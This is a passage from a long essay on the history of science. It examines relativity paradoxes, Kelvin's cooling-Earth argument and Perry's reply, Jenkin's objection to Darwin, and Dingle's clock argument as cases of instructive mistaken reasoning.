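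It is much harder to show that these things would not exist without Einstein's objection. Landsman says that quantum cryptography and much of quantum computing would have been unthinkable without it, while Wiseman traces them directly to it but allows that they have other origins. Entanglement was already part of the mathematics of quantum mechanics, and someone else might have drawn attention to it. But Wiseman notes that the logician George Boole had formulated inequalities like Bell's more than a century before Bell, as conditions that any possible set of observations must satisfy. Physicists could have applied them to entangled particles at any time after 1935, but Bell, who finally did so, was one of the few who thought that Einstein's argument still needed an answer.

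## Paradoxes of relativity and the assumptions they uncovered

Einstein trusted locality partly because of relativity, his theory of space, time and motion. In arguments about relativity, he was usually the one answering objections. Many of these were paradoxes, apparent contradictions drawn from the theory by steps that look sound. Five of them, including one Einstein devised himself, show what such arguments can reveal.

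Special relativity, which he published in 1905, starts from two principles. The laws of physics are the same for everyone who moves uniformly, at a constant speed in a straight line, and all such people measure the same speed of light, c. Physicists call the system of rulers and clocks that moves along with an observer a frame. Einstein deduced that a moving clock runs slow (time dilation) and that a moving object is shorter in its direction of motion (length contraction), both by the factor

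√(1 − v²/c²)

where v is the speed. At 0.8 of the speed of light the factor is 0.6, so a moving clock advances 36 minutes in an hour and a 10-metre ladder measures 6 metres. Both effects are mutual. When two people pass each other, each finds that the other's clock is the slow one.

This would be a contradiction if everyone agreed about which distant events happen at the same time, but they do not. Suppose a lamp flashes in the middle of a moving railway carriage. For the passengers, the light reaches both ends at once. For someone on the platform, light also travels at the same speed in both directions, but the rear wall moves towards the flash and the front wall moves away from it, so the light reaches the rear wall first. Physicists call this the relativity of simultaneity. If two clocks a distance L apart agree in the frame where they are at rest, then in a frame where they move at speed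 v along the line between them, the rear clock is ahead by

vL/c²

Observers moving relative to each other can disagree about whether two events happen at the same time. In everyday life the difference is too small to notice, so people assume without realising it that "at the same time" means the same for everyone. Several of the paradoxes depend on this assumption.

### The twins

Einstein noted in 1905 that a clock that travels and returns will be behind an identical clock that stayed put. He called this a "peculiar consequence", and Weinstein (2012), in *Einstein's Clocks and Langevin's Twins*, stresses that Einstein did not present it as a paradox about people. The French physicist Paul Langevin described a human traveller in April 1911, in a lecture to philosophers in Bologna. He said that anyone willing to give up two years of life could see the Earth two centuries later by flying to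 a star and back at very nearly the speed of light. *A tale of two twins* (2012) points out that Langevin's article contains neither a paradox nor twins. The mathematician Hermann Weyl made the travellers twin brothers in 1918.

Suppose a woman flies at 0.8 of the speed of light to a star 4 light years away, turns round at once and flies home, while her twin brother stays on Earth. For him the trip takes 10 years. Her clock runs at 0.6 of the normal rate, so she ages 6 years. But she can say that the Earth went away and came back while she sat still. By that reasoning his clock ran slow, and he should have aged only 3.6 years during her 6. They cannot each be younger than the other when they meet.

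The travelling twin was in one frame on the way out and another on the way home, and "now on Earth" means a different moment in each. The twin paradox argument treats her as if she had been in one frame for the whole trip, as her brother was.

| Moment | Her clock (years) | Earth's clock, by her reckoning (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Departure | 0 | 0 |
| Just before she turns | 3 | 1.8 |
| Just after she turns | 3 | 8.2 |
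| Return | 6 | 10 |

Her brother calculates that she turns around in year 5. At the turn, her outbound frame places the present on Earth 3.2 years earlier than that (vL/c² = 0.8 × 4), and her inbound frame places it 3.2 years later. The present on Earth therefore shifts by 6.4 years. Her brother ages another 1.8 years during each leg, as measured in her frames, so the total is 1.8 + 6.4 + 1.8 = 10 years. Nothing happens to him at the turn, since she only changes which events on Earth she counts as happening now.

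Counting signals, as Langevin did, avoids relying on a distant "now". If the Earth sends a greeting every year, the traveller receives one during her three years out, because she is moving away from the signals, and nine during her three years back, for a total of ten. If she also sends one every year, her brother receives three in the first nine years and three in the last year, for a total of six. Both of them agree on the two totals.

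The German geophysicist Emil Wiechert accepted the calculation in 1911 but thought that it gave some uniform motions a special status, which suggested an ether, the medium that physicists had once believed light waves travelled in. Max von Laue, a colleague of Einstein's, replied that December that of all the ways to get from one meeting to another, uniform motion takes the most time by the traveller's own clock. He argued that this does not give one motion a special status, just as the fact that two points determine a straight line does not give space a special direction. The objection prompted a clear statement of the geometry behind the effect. Wiechert later improved the puzzle by having the outward traveller pass her clock reading to someone already flying towards the Earth, instead of turning round. The total is still 6 years, so the traveller's acceleration matters only because it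 takes her from one frame to another.

Others insisted that the contradiction was real. Ernst Gehrcke, a physicist in Berlin, argued in 1912 that relativity predicts opposite results depending on which clock one regards as moving. Even some supporters of the theory thought that the clocks must agree when they meet again. Einstein answered in *Dialogue about Objections to the Theory of Relativity* (Einstein, 1918), where a character called Kritikus states the case clearly and at length, and a relativist replies that special relativity treats only unaccelerated frames as equivalent. Kritikus then raises a better objection. Einstein's later theory, general relativity, allows accelerated frames too, so the traveller should be able to count as being at rest throughout. The relativist answers that she can, but she must then say that a gravitational field appeared when her engines fired. Her brother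 is high up in this field, so his clock runs faster than hers, through the same effect that Bohr used against the photon box in 1930. Opponents called such fields fictitious because no mass produces them. According to the editors' notes to the Einstein Papers' *Dialogue about Relativity*, Gehrcke replied in 1919 that Einstein had in effect abandoned the principle of relativity. Weinstein connects Gehrcke with an anti-Semitic campaign against the theory, so it is unclear whether any answer would have satisfied him.

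The philosopher Henri Bergson spoke at the same 1911 congress as Langevin, and *The Theories of Relativity and Bergson's Philosophy of Duration and Simultaneity* (2020) credits Langevin's lecture with starting the discussion among philosophers. In 1922 Bergson argued that the twins must age equally, and compared the difference between their times to the way people look smaller as they walk away. From the 1950s, the British physicist and philosopher Herbert Dingle campaigned against relativity with similar claims.

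This objection was weaker than Poisson's. Einstein had limited the principle of relativity to uniform motion from the start, and by 1922 Laue's reply had been in print for a decade. The contradiction would be real if all motion were relative, but that is a natural yet inaccurate summary of the theory. In 1971 Joseph Hafele and Richard Keating flew four atomic clocks round the world on airliners, and the clocks ended up differing from those on the ground by about the amount relativity predicts.

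### The ladder and the barn

A runner carries a 10-metre ladder at 0.8 of the speed of light through a barn 6 metres long, with a door at each end. In the barn's frame the ladder is 6 metres long, so a farmer can close both doors at once with the ladder inside, then immediately open them to let it out. In the ladder's frame the ladder is 10 metres long and the barn only 3.6 metres, so it seems that the ladder cannot fit, although the doors did close.

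The ladder fits inside the barn if both its ends are inside at the same time, so whether it fits depends on the frame. In the ladder's frame, the exit door closes and reopens just before the front of the ladder reaches it, and the entrance door closes about 27 nanoseconds later. In that time the barn moves 6.4 metres along the ladder. The barn is 3.6 metres long in this frame, so the back of the 10-metre ladder is just inside when the entrance door closes. In both frames, neither door touches the ladder.

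If the farmer keeps the exit door shut, the paradox uncovers a second assumption, that the ladder is perfectly rigid, which relativity does not allow. In the ladder's frame, the front end hits the closed door while 6.4 metres of ladder are still outside the barn. The collision cannot affect the back end immediately, because no push can travel along the ladder faster than light. The push takes at least 33 nanoseconds to reach the back end, which enters the barn after only 27. By the time the push arrives, the front of the ladder will have moved 8 metres towards the back, and the ladder will be at most 2 metres long.

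Nobody seems to have offered this puzzle as a refutation of relativity. In 1961 the physicist Wolfgang Rindler published a forerunner, about whether a man walking very fast over a grating would fall through, along with its solution.

### Bell's spaceships

Edmond Dewan and Michael Beran published another puzzle in 1959, and John Bell later made it famous. Two identical spaceships sit one behind the other, joined by a taut thread too weak to affect their motion. In the frame of the launch site, they start at the same moment and accelerate identically. The puzzle is whether the thread breaks.

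The thread between Bell's two spaceships breaks because the ships do the same thing at the same time in the launch frame, and so stay the same distance apart in that frame. If the gap was 100 metres at the start, it is still 100 metres when the ships reach 0.8 of the speed of light. A 100-metre thread moving freely at that speed would be 60 metres long, so to span the gap it has to stretch to five thirds of its natural length. *Bell's Spaceships* (2017) describes two tempting wrong answers. One is that the distance between the ships contracts and the thread sags, and the other is that the thread and the distance contract together, so nothing happens to the thread. Both assume that the gap shrinks as a solid object would.

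The people on board agree that the thread breaks but explain it differently. To them, the front ship reached each speed first, so it pulled away from the other. To keep the thread intact, the front ship would have to accelerate slightly less than the rear one. According to Ceresuela and Llosa's *On the Bell's spaceships paradox and proper length for accelerated bodies* (2018), Dewan and Beran wanted to show that length contraction is physically real, since it can cause measurable stresses.

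Bell wrote in 1976 that the question came up in the canteen at CERN, where a distinguished experimental physicist refused to accept that the thread would break and thought Bell had misinterpreted relativity. They appealed to the Theory Division, and Bell's informal poll there produced "a clear consensus that the thread would not break". He added that many people who get this wrong at first get it right on further reflection. Bell, who turned out to be right, is the only source for the poll. *Analysis of Bell's spaceships "paradox"* (2017) suggests that the theorists may have been rejecting his ether-based explanation rather than his prediction. That is a generous reading of what Bell wrote. The mistake has persisted. *Life in the Rindler Reference Frame* (2017) discusses a later physicist, Motl, who wrote that Bell had not understood relativity. Motl had solved a different problem, in which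 the ships keep a constant distance by their own measurements.

### Ehrenfest's disc

Paul Ehrenfest found a harder problem in 1909. Max Born had just proposed a definition of a rigid body for relativity, in which each small part keeps the same length as measured by someone moving with it. Ehrenfest asked what happens when such a body starts to spin.

A disc with a radius of 10 metres has a circumference of about 63 metres. If it spins so that the rim moves at 0.8 of the speed of light, each piece of the rim moves along its own length and contracts to 0.6 of that length, so the rim should measure about 38 metres. Each piece of a spoke moves sideways and does not contract, so the radius is still 10 metres. But no circle in the laboratory can have a radius of 10 metres and a circumference of 38 metres.

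Ehrenfest had shown that a disc cannot start spinning and remain rigid in Born's sense. Measured in the laboratory, neighbouring pieces of the rim speed up in the same way and stay the same distance apart, so the material between them stretches like the thread between Bell's two ships. Einstein told the philosopher Joseph Petzoldt in 1919 that a rigid disc would have to snap. Other physicists had reached the same conclusion as Ehrenfest by more general mathematics. Sauer (2007), in *The Einstein-Varićak Correspondence on Relativistic Rigid Rotation*, explains that the motion of one point of a Born-rigid body determines the motion of all the rest, whereas an ordinary rigid body can also turn freely in any direction.

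For Ehrenfest this was a real objection. Giovanelli argues in *Appearance and Reality* that Ehrenfest wanted physicists to keep the rigid body and reject the new theory, while Einstein was prepared to give up the rigid body instead. Ehrenfest's premise was reasonable, since all of mechanics had relied on rigid bodies and Einstein himself defined length with rigid rods. Many physicists thought the theory was in crisis, and Arnold Sommerfeld admitted in January 1910 that he had found nothing to replace the old concept of a rigid body. In April, Einstein told the Croatian mathematician Vladimir Varićak that he was not worried, because no rod can be perfectly rigid. If you strike one end, the other end cannot respond until a signal has had time to reach it.

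Varićak and Vladimir Ignatowski argued against Ehrenfest that contraction in Einstein's theory is only an appearance, due to how people set their clocks, so a spinning disc should be under no stress. Ehrenfest replied with a thought experiment in which marks along the disc's radius and rim are copied onto tracing paper, once when the disc is at rest and once when it is spinning, each time at a single instant. The two copies would show the same radius but different rims. Einstein agreed with Ehrenfest. He said that contraction is apparent in the sense that it disappears for someone moving with the object, but also real, because an experiment could detect it.

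As Giovanelli points out, the theorists in Bell's story repeated Varićak's assumption about sixty years later. By then nearly every physicist accepted relativity, and few had any reason to study the dispute in which Einstein had answered Varićak. Mill had predicted that people who no longer need to defend an opinion forget the grounds for it, and the story supports his prediction, though it is only one anecdote. Bell drew a different lesson from Einstein's. He thought the stresses showed that contraction is a physical effect that must be explained by forces between molecules, and philosophers of physics still disagree about this.

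The disc also raises a question about geometry. Suppose that people living on it measure it with short rulers that are free to contract. Rulers laid along the rim are shorter in the laboratory frame, so more of them fit. The people find a circumference of about 105 metres and a diameter of 20 metres, a ratio of 5.2 instead of π. In this sense the geometry of the disc is not Euclidean. Rizzi and Ruggiero (2008), in *Space geometry of rotating platforms*, defend this standard answer and list three others that physicists have proposed. Lorentz and Eddington thought that the radius contracts as well, others held that rotation causes no contraction, and a few suggested that the disc bends into a bowl.

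Part of the trouble is that people on a spinning disc cannot agree on a common time. If they synchronise each clock on the rim with the next one, all the way round, the last clock disagrees with the first. In 1913 the French physicist Georges Sagnac sent light both ways round a rotating platform and took the difference in arrival times as evidence against relativity, but relativity predicts that difference from this mismatch of clocks. Wang and Shi (2026), in *Relativity from the Perspectives of Observers*, trace much of the early controversy over rigid bodies to confusing a coordinate system with the people who make the measurements.

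Einstein came to see the disc as a clue about gravity. According to his equivalence principle, acceleration has effects like those of a gravitational field, so someone on a spinning disc may regard the outward pull as gravity. If measurements on the disc do not fit Euclidean geometry, measurements in a gravitational field probably do not either. He wrote in a 1912 paper on gravity that Euclidean geometry most probably fails in a rotating system. Soon afterwards he began to describe gravity by the metric, the mathematical object that gives the distances and times between neighbouring points in a curved spacetime.

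The historian John Stachel therefore called the disc the "missing link" between special and general relativity. The timing supports him, since Sauer places the 1912 remark only a few weeks before the crucial change. However, Weinstein (2015), in *Einstein's Uniformly Rotating Disk and the Hole Argument*, notes that Einstein did not mention the disc again in his papers on gravitation until 1916. The historians Giulio Maltese and Lucia Orlando suggest that Born's mathematics for rigid bodies may have led Einstein to curved geometry.

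Even if the disc was the link, it is unclear how much credit Ehrenfest deserves. Born recalled that Einstein remarked, straight after Born's lecture in September 1909, that a rigid body at rest could never start to rotate. On 29 September, the day Ehrenfest sent his note, Einstein wrote to Sommerfeld that he thought the rotating rigid body was very important for extending relativity. He would probably have thought about the disc without Ehrenfest. But in February 1910 he cited Ehrenfest when he called it the most interesting problem in relativity, and the public argument kept his attention on the problem.

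### Einstein's hole

In 1913 Einstein was looking for equations describing how matter determines the metric. He wanted them to be generally covariant, meaning they take the same form in every coordinate system, or way of labelling places and times. He could not find any that also gave Newton's law of gravity in ordinary conditions. *The Hole Argument* (2020) describes him as tantalisingly close to the right equations that year. But he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published equations that hold only in some coordinate systems, and Einstein soon argued that nothing better was possible.

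He imagined a region of spacetime that contains no matter, which he called a hole. Suppose the equations are generally covariant and the gravitational field has a peak at a point in the hole labelled 3. If we relabel the points inside the hole so that this point becomes 4, and leave the labels outside alone, the same field has its peak at 4 in the new labels. Because the equations have the same form in both sets of labels, a field with its peak at 4 must also solve them in the old labels, where 4 is a different point. The equations therefore allow the peak to be in either place, even though the matter outside the hole is exactly the same.

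Einstein thought that matter should determine the field completely, so he concluded that the equations could not be generally covariant. In November 1913 he wrote that their lack of covariance had once bothered him but had "proved to be unavoidable". De Haro (2023), in *On the Hole Argument and the physical interpretation of General Relativity*, presents the hole argument as a consequence of his failure to find covariant equations. If so, the argument gave him a reason to stop worrying about the failure but did not cause it. Weinstein describes him in 1914 as defensive and unable to hear criticism of the theory.

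Einstein changed his mind around October 1915, when he discovered that his equations failed for a rotating system, which they were supposed to handle. He returned to general covariance and published the correct equations in November, without mentioning the hole argument. In December Ehrenfest asked him what had become of it. Einstein replied that the mathematics had been right but that he had misunderstood the result. If two particles collide at the peak, they collide at 3 in one solution and at 4 in the other, but at the peak in both. All observations consist of coincidences of this kind, such as a pointer lining up with a mark on a scale. The two solutions contain all the same coincidences, so they describe the same situation.

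In 1913 Einstein had assumed, without noticing, that a point in empty space has an identity of its own, so that it matters whether the peak is at this point or that one. Hardly anyone else would have noticed either, because in earlier physics space is a fixed stage on which things happen. This was the most deeply hidden of the five premises, and Einstein was slow to find it. According to *Some Philosophical Prehistory of the (Earman-Norton) Hole Argument* (2018), it is not clear whether this insight led him back to general covariance, or whether he returned for other reasons and then needed an answer to his own objection. The failure over rotation makes the second more likely. If so, the hole argument did little to help him find his equations, and may well have held him back. Its value was in what he learned about the equations when he had to explain where it went wrong.

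Stachel revived interest in the argument in 1980, and in 1987 the philosophers John Earman and John Norton turned it against substantivalism, the view that spacetime exists independently of the matter in it. *The Hole Argument and Beyond, Part I* (2023) takes this to mean that spacetime points are objects. If they are, Earman and Norton argued, a field that peaks at one point and a field that peaks at another are different states of the world. General relativity allows both with the same matter and the same events outside the hole. Substantivalists must therefore say that the theory does not determine what happens in the hole, though nobody could observe the difference. *Gauges, Holes, and their 'Connections'* reports that Earman and Norton thought this "far too heavy a price to pay" for a doctrine that makes no empirical difference.

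The derivation is essentially Einstein's, but they kept general covariance, which he had given up, and rejected the independent points instead. Some substantivalists reply that points can be objects even if it makes no difference which of them carries the peak. Physicists mostly avoid the dispute. *General covariance and the objectivity of space-time point-events* explains that they count such solutions as physically equivalent.

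### Refutations and exercises

Ehrenfest thought that the disc was a reason to reject relativity, whereas Rindler knew the answer to his ladder and barn puzzle before he published it. Only someone who draws the false conclusion and believes it, as Ehrenfest did, has put forward a strong mistaken argument. Rindler's puzzle is therefore no evidence that such arguments help science, however useful it is to students. Neither is Bell's thread. It revealed a mistake that many experts were making, but Bell was not making it, and his conclusion about the thread already followed from the theory they accepted.

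Sincere objectors have more reason to press their objections, as Peirce would have expected, and the theory's defenders have more reason to look for a full answer. While dealing with problems that someone took seriously, Laue, Herglotz and Einstein each worked out something about relativity that nobody had stated clearly before. But sincere objectors can also get stuck in their mistakes. Einstein believed the hole argument for two years, whereas the ladder paradox has not misled anyone for that long.

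The same puzzle can be used to explain relativity at one time and to argue against it at another. Langevin described the traveller to explain the theory, Gehrcke and Bergson saw a contradiction in similar stories, and teachers now assign the twin paradox as homework. Ehrenfest used the rotating disc against the theory in 1909, and Einstein used a rotating circle in his 1916 review of general relativity to explain why coordinates no longer have a direct physical meaning.

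## Mistaken arguments that delayed science or taught it little

Einstein's hole argument misled mainly Einstein, for about two years. The Glasgow physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, made a mistaken argument about the age of the Earth that influenced geology for more than forty years. Failures like his, and failures from which nobody learned much, are a harder test of the claim that strong mistaken arguments contribute to progress.

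### Kelvin's cooling Earth

In the mid-nineteenth century, many British geologists followed Charles Lyell, who explained mountains and valleys by the processes at work today, acting at roughly their present strength for an enormous time. When Kelvin asked the geologist Andrew Ramsay in 1867 whether geological history might have taken ten billion years, Ramsay said yes.

Kelvin thought this ignored the physics of heat, which he had helped to found. The ground gets hotter with depth wherever people have dug far enough, so heat must be flowing out of the Earth, and the supply cannot be endless. Lyell had suggested that chemical reactions underground produce the heat, and that electric currents due to the heat then reverse the reactions. Kelvin was right to reject this idea, which he compared in his April 1862 paper *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* to expecting a self-winding clock to run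 for ever.

He then calculated how long the cooling had taken. He supposed that the whole Earth had once been solid and as hot as melting rock, and that its surface had cooled quickly and stayed cool. Heat then escapes by conduction, from the outside inwards. The geophysicists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter, in American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007), compare this to putting a hot turkey in a freezer. After five minutes the outer centimetre has cooled, and after twenty minutes the outer two. Because the cold layer thickens with the square root of time, the temperature rises less and less steeply with depth. For an initial temperature V above that of the surface, and a time t, the gradient at the surface is

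G = V/√(πκt)

Here κ is the thermal diffusivity, which measures how fast temperature differences even out in rock. Solving for the time gives the age:

t = V²/(πκG²)

Kelvin took 7,000 °F for V, and 400 square feet a year for κ, from thermometers buried near Edinburgh. For G he used the accepted average of 1 °F for every 50 feet of depth. Then

t = 7,000²/(3.14 × 400 × 0.02²) ≈ 97 million years

Kelvin's own estimate of the Earth's age was 98 million years. He set the limits at 20 and 400 million years because measured underground temperature gradients ranged from one degree in 15 feet to one in 110, and because, as he admitted, nobody knew how high temperatures alter rock.

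Kelvin stated and defended his main premises. He thought slow chemical burning deep underground was extremely improbable, so he concluded that the Earth had no large source of new heat. In the same paper he argued that the interior is solid. Experiments suggested that rock shrinks by about 20 per cent when it freezes, so any early crust would have cracked and sunk. He had also argued that the Earth as a whole is more rigid than glass, and probably than steel. His separate estimate for the Sun supported him. The only source he knew that could power it was the energy released when its matter fell together, which would last no more than 100 million years at the present rate.

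This was a strong argument. When the biologist Thomas Huxley defended the geologists in 1869, he could not answer the physics and only tried to separate the theory of evolution from the question of time, according to Burchfield's *Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth* (1975).

### Perry's objection

In 1894 the politician Lord Salisbury used Kelvin's figures against natural selection in an address to the British Association. John Perry, an engineer and former assistant of Kelvin's, had thought the calculation sound, but after reading the address he decided he had a duty to question Kelvin's assumptions. He wrote to Kelvin privately, failed to persuade him, and published his criticism in *Nature* in January 1895.

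In Kelvin's model the surface gradient falls because the cold layer thickens. Perry pointed out that the layer will stop thickening if something carries heat up from the deep interior faster than conduction does. Suppose that a solid lid 50 km thick covers a fluid that keeps itself stirred by convection, as water does in a heated pan. The whole interior then cools together, and the gradient in the lid is just the interior's temperature T divided by the lid's thickness L. Heat escapes through the Earth's surface, while the store of heat fills its volume, so for an Earth of radius R

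dT/dt = −3κT/(RL)

With Kelvin's value of κ, the interior's temperature falls by about 30 per cent every billion years. The starting temperature of 3,900 °C gives a gradient of 78 °C per kilometre, which takes about 2.2 billion years to fall to the 36 °C per kilometre that Kelvin used. Perry found that his model allowed any age up to two or three billion years.

Kelvin believed that the Earth's interior was too rigid to flow. Perry answered with one of Kelvin's own demonstrations, in which bullets sink through a layer of hard cobbler's wax over several months while corks rise through it. Perry granted that rock is not wax, but "10⁹ years is a long time, and the forces are great". Kelvin's collaborator Peter Guthrie Tait replied that no data could decide between the two sets of assumptions. Perry said that in that case Kelvin had no right to name a maximum age. Perry had the stronger argument,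 because one plausible alternative is enough to defeat a claim that the Earth could not be older.

Kelvin did look for more evidence. Perry had also suggested that rock might conduct heat better when hot, and in one version he assumed that conductivity rose 75 per cent for every 100 °C. In *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth* (1895), Kelvin reported measurements by Robert Weber, who found no real change in basalt and marble, and a decrease in rock salt, anhydrite and quartz. That was a fair reply to this version. Perry had meanwhile sent *Nature* a more careful solution, *On the Age of the Earth*, for rock whose properties vary with temperature. But Kelvin's measurements had no bearing on convection in a fluid.

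New evidence then led Kelvin further from the truth. Carl Barus had found that diabase, a rock similar to basalt, melts below 1,200 °C, less than a third of the temperature Kelvin had assumed. Kelvin's formula made the Earth's age depend on the square of that temperature, so his estimate fell to about a tenth of its earlier value. After allowing for the effect of pressure, the American geologist Clarence King arrived at 24 million years, and Kelvin accepted roughly that figure. The measurements justified this revision if the Earth's interior was solid, which Kelvin never seriously doubted.

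Historians disagree about how other scientists responded to Perry. Burchfield found the reaction generally favourable, while England and his colleagues think that everyone missed the point. Both are partly right. Edward Poulton, a zoologist at Oxford, and Archibald Geikie, a leading geologist, welcomed Perry's letter because it showed that Kelvin could be wrong. In a newspaper report of his remarks, Papers Past's *Geological Time*, Geikie complains that physicists had granted geologists 100 million years and then cut the grant slice by slice, like Lear's daughters. But many who liked Perry's conclusion did not follow the mathematics, and few took up the idea of a flowing interior. Osmond Fisher did. He had long believed in a partly fluid Earth, and he concluded that convection would raise the estimate of its age much as Perry's better-conducting rock would. In the *Geological Magazine* that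 year, *On the Age of the World* treated Kelvin's conductivity measurements as almost certainly fatal to Perry's hypothesis. Perry revered Kelvin and did not press the matter.

Radioactivity heats the Earth from within, but England and his colleagues show that including it would hardly have changed Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age. In 100 million years conduction can draw heat only from the outer 100 km, about 5 per cent of the volume of the mantle, the thick layer of rock beneath the crust. Radioactive heat made deeper down would not have reached the surface. Physicists did eventually use radioactivity to date rocks directly, and the age is now put at 4.5 billion years. The common belief that Kelvin went wrong because he did not know about radioactivity owes much to Ernest Rutherford, who often told how he had pleased the aged Kelvin at a lecture in 1904 by saying that Kelvin had limited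 the age of the Earth provided that nobody discovered a new source of heat.

### What the argument cost and gave geology

Leonard Wilson, a historian of geology, thinks Kelvin did damage from 1865 to 1903, when a generation of geologists grew up unsure of their principles. R. H. Dott thinks Kelvin prepared the way for the modern view of a changing Earth. Burchfield's view is closer to Dott's. Geologists gave up the idea of unlimited time and began to measure how fast rivers carry sediment and how thick the strata are. They would probably have started measuring eventually, but no other problem encouraged it more than the Earth's age.

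Many geologists assumed that Kelvin was roughly right and chose the uncertain figures in their own estimates of the Earth's age accordingly. Their results agreed with his, and readers mistook this for independent confirmation. Writers cited Geikie as an independent authority for almost a quarter of a century before he published a calculation of his own, though he had already accepted Kelvin's result. William McGee, an American geologist, was more candid about the uncertainty, and in 1893 he put the Earth's age between 10 million and 5 trillion years.

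England and his colleagues suggest that the mistake did more harm than this. If geologists had understood Perry, they would have known that the mantle flows, and might have accepted decades earlier that continents move. This is doubtful, because the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed around 1930 that convection in the mantle moves the continents, and most of his colleagues kept rejecting the idea until the 1960s.

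### Jenkin and the swamping of variations

Fleeming Jenkin, an engineer and Kelvin's partner in the telegraph business, used Kelvin's figures against Charles Darwin before Salisbury did. He did so in an unsigned 1867 review of *On the Origin of Species*, which biologists remember for a different objection.

Like almost everyone at the time, Jenkin assumed that offspring are a blend of their parents. Darwin later summarised the argument with the example of a pair of animals that have 200 young, of which two survive to breed. One of the young has a new peculiarity that doubles its chance of surviving, but only to 2 per cent. If it survives, it mates with an ordinary partner. Its young have half the peculiarity, its grandchildren a quarter, and the advantage soon disappears.

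Jenkin was right that, with blending, selection could do almost nothing with one rare variation. In a stable population, the number of descendants doubles each time an animal's peculiarity halves, so without selection the total amount of it stays the same. Natural selection increases that total. If the full peculiarity doubles the chance of survival, half of it multiplies the chance by 1.5, a quarter by 1.25, and so on. The product of all these factors is only about 4.8, so a single animal would contribute less than five times its own peculiarity, spread over the whole population.

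Blending also destroys ordinary differences, such as those in height. If each child is the average of two parents who pair at random, and V is the variance, the usual measure of how much individuals differ, then the variance among the children is

(V + V)/4 = V/2

If inheritance blended the parents' traits, less than a thousandth of the variation would remain after ten generations. People often credit this result to Jenkin, but his argument concerned rare single variations. The statistician Ronald Fisher drew the general conclusion in 1930 and pointed out that, to keep variation constant, half of it would have to be new in every generation.

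Darwin told Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently, that Jenkin had convinced him on the narrower point about single variations. He wrote in the 1869 edition of the *Origin* that he had not appreciated how rarely they could last. He put more weight on small differences that many individuals share, which he had always thought more important. This change answers Jenkin's argument about rare variations, but it answers Fisher's calculation only if new variation arises at a remarkably high rate.

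Jenkin's objection succeeded against part of Darwin's theory, and with hindsight it showed that Darwin needed a different account of inheritance, but it did not lead anyone to find one. By 1865 Darwin had already drafted his own account, in which every part of the body sheds particles that collect in the reproductive organs. Gregor Mendel published his experiments with peas in 1866, a year before Jenkin's review. He found that parents pass on hereditary factors whole, so variation does not decay. Biologists overlooked his work until 1900, and those who rediscovered it were studying plant crosses, not trying to answer Jenkin.

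Anyone could have tested the assumption of blending. It implies that the grandchildren of a cross should be as uniform as the children, but breeders knew that the grandchildren vary far more. Darwin had called this a curious fact in the first edition of the *Origin*, but neither he nor Jenkin connected it with Jenkin's objection.

### Dingle's clocks

Herbert Dingle had written two introductions to relativity and been president of the Royal Astronomical Society. In the 1950s he argued that the travelling twin should not come back younger. He later dropped that argument as inconclusive and adopted a simpler one. According to relativity, each of two clocks in uniform relative motion runs slower than the other. No clock can be both slower and faster than another, so he concluded that the theory contradicts itself.

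In a 1962 letter to *Nature*, he gave the example of two clocks, A and B, separating at about 0.87 times the speed of light, the speed at which moving clocks run at half the normal rate. He argued that, by Einstein's equations, B reads 6 when A reads 12, and A reads 3 when B reads 6, so A reads both 12 and 3.

The two readings come from different clocks. Suppose that the numbers are hours and that both clocks read zero as B passes A. After travelling 10.4 light-hours, B passes another clock, C, which is at rest relative to A and synchronised with it. B reads 6 and C reads 12. For someone travelling with B, clock A reads 3 at that moment, because A and C are out of step by vL/c², which is 0.87 × 10.4, or about 9 hours. Dingle had assumed that "at that moment" means the same for everyone, although Einstein had explained in his first paper on relativity that it does not.

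Leading physicists replied, including Max Born in *Nature* in 1963. In 1967 the journal printed Dingle's case with a reply by William McCrea directly after it. MacTutor's *Herbert Dingle*, a biography on a history of mathematics website, reports that McCrea objected to Dingle's use of distant simultaneity. After a long correspondence, John Synge concluded that Dingle's idea of regularly running clocks was incompatible with the theory. Dingle still thought his critics had avoided the question, and said so in a 1972 book. Hafele and Keating's flying clocks could not settle the matter either, because an experiment can show that a prediction is true, but only analysis can show whether a theory contradicts itself.

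Lambare (2026), in *On Dingle's rebuttal of the special theory of relativity*, traces Dingle's error to his notation. Dingle wrote one equation comparing B with C and another comparing B with A, and used the same two letters in both. The equations concern different events and contain four quantities, not two. Lambare recommends the argument as homework, and asks why explanations by such eminent people never persuaded Dingle. Dingle still has sympathisers. Sochi (2024), in *Herbert Dingle and "Science at the Crossroads"*, accepts the equations of relativity but holds that Einstein's interpretation of them is contradictory. But Dingle derived his two readings from the equations, and the same equations reconcile them.

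This was a poor argument, because Dingle had taught the subject for decades and textbooks already used the false assumption as an example of what to avoid. He had made a more useful attack in 1937, when he accused the cosmologist Edward Milne and others of inventing hypotheses first and looking for observations afterwards. *Nature* printed a fifteen-page supplement with responses from sixteen scientists. Dingle's view lost, but according to MacTutor the debate helped shape the methods of cosmology. Scientists had not yet settled how to study the universe as a whole, so his opponents had to work out an answer.

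### Features that go with a useful failure

In January 1981 Nick Herbert, a physicist in California, designed a telegraph meant to send messages faster than light. The sender measures one of two entangled photons in one of two ways. The receiver has the other photon but cannot tell from it alone which way the sender chose, so Herbert proposed copying it many times with a laser and measuring the copies. Two referees found no fundamental flaw. Another, Asher Peres, reported that the paper must be wrong but recommended publishing it, because he could not find the error and thought it was likely to be instructive. David Kaiser and Angela Creager tell the story in *The Right Way to Get It Wrong* (Scientific American, 2012).

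Three groups soon found the error. Quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state. Because the theory is linear, a machine that turns state a into aa, and b into bb, must turn the combination a + b into aa + bb. Two true copies would be (a + b)(a + b), which also contains ab and ba. In 1984 Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard used this no-cloning theorem to design a cipher whose users can detect an eavesdropper, because she cannot copy their photons without disturbing them.

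| Failed argument | Conclusion | Wait for a decisive answer or test | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, 1818 | A disc's shadow would have a bright centre, which is absurd | Months | Strong evidence for the wave theory |
| Kelvin, 1862 | The Earth is at most 400 million years old | 33 years to Perry, over 40 to radioactive dating | Geologists measured time, but allowed too little |
| Jenkin, 1867 | A single new variation cannot spread | 33 years to the recovery of Mendel's work | Darwin relied less on single variations |
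| Ehrenfest, 1909 | A spinning disc contradicts relativity | Under two years | Physicists gave up perfectly rigid bodies |
| Einstein, 1927 | An experimenter can learn the path and keep the fringes | A day | Bohr applied the uncertainty principle to apparatus |
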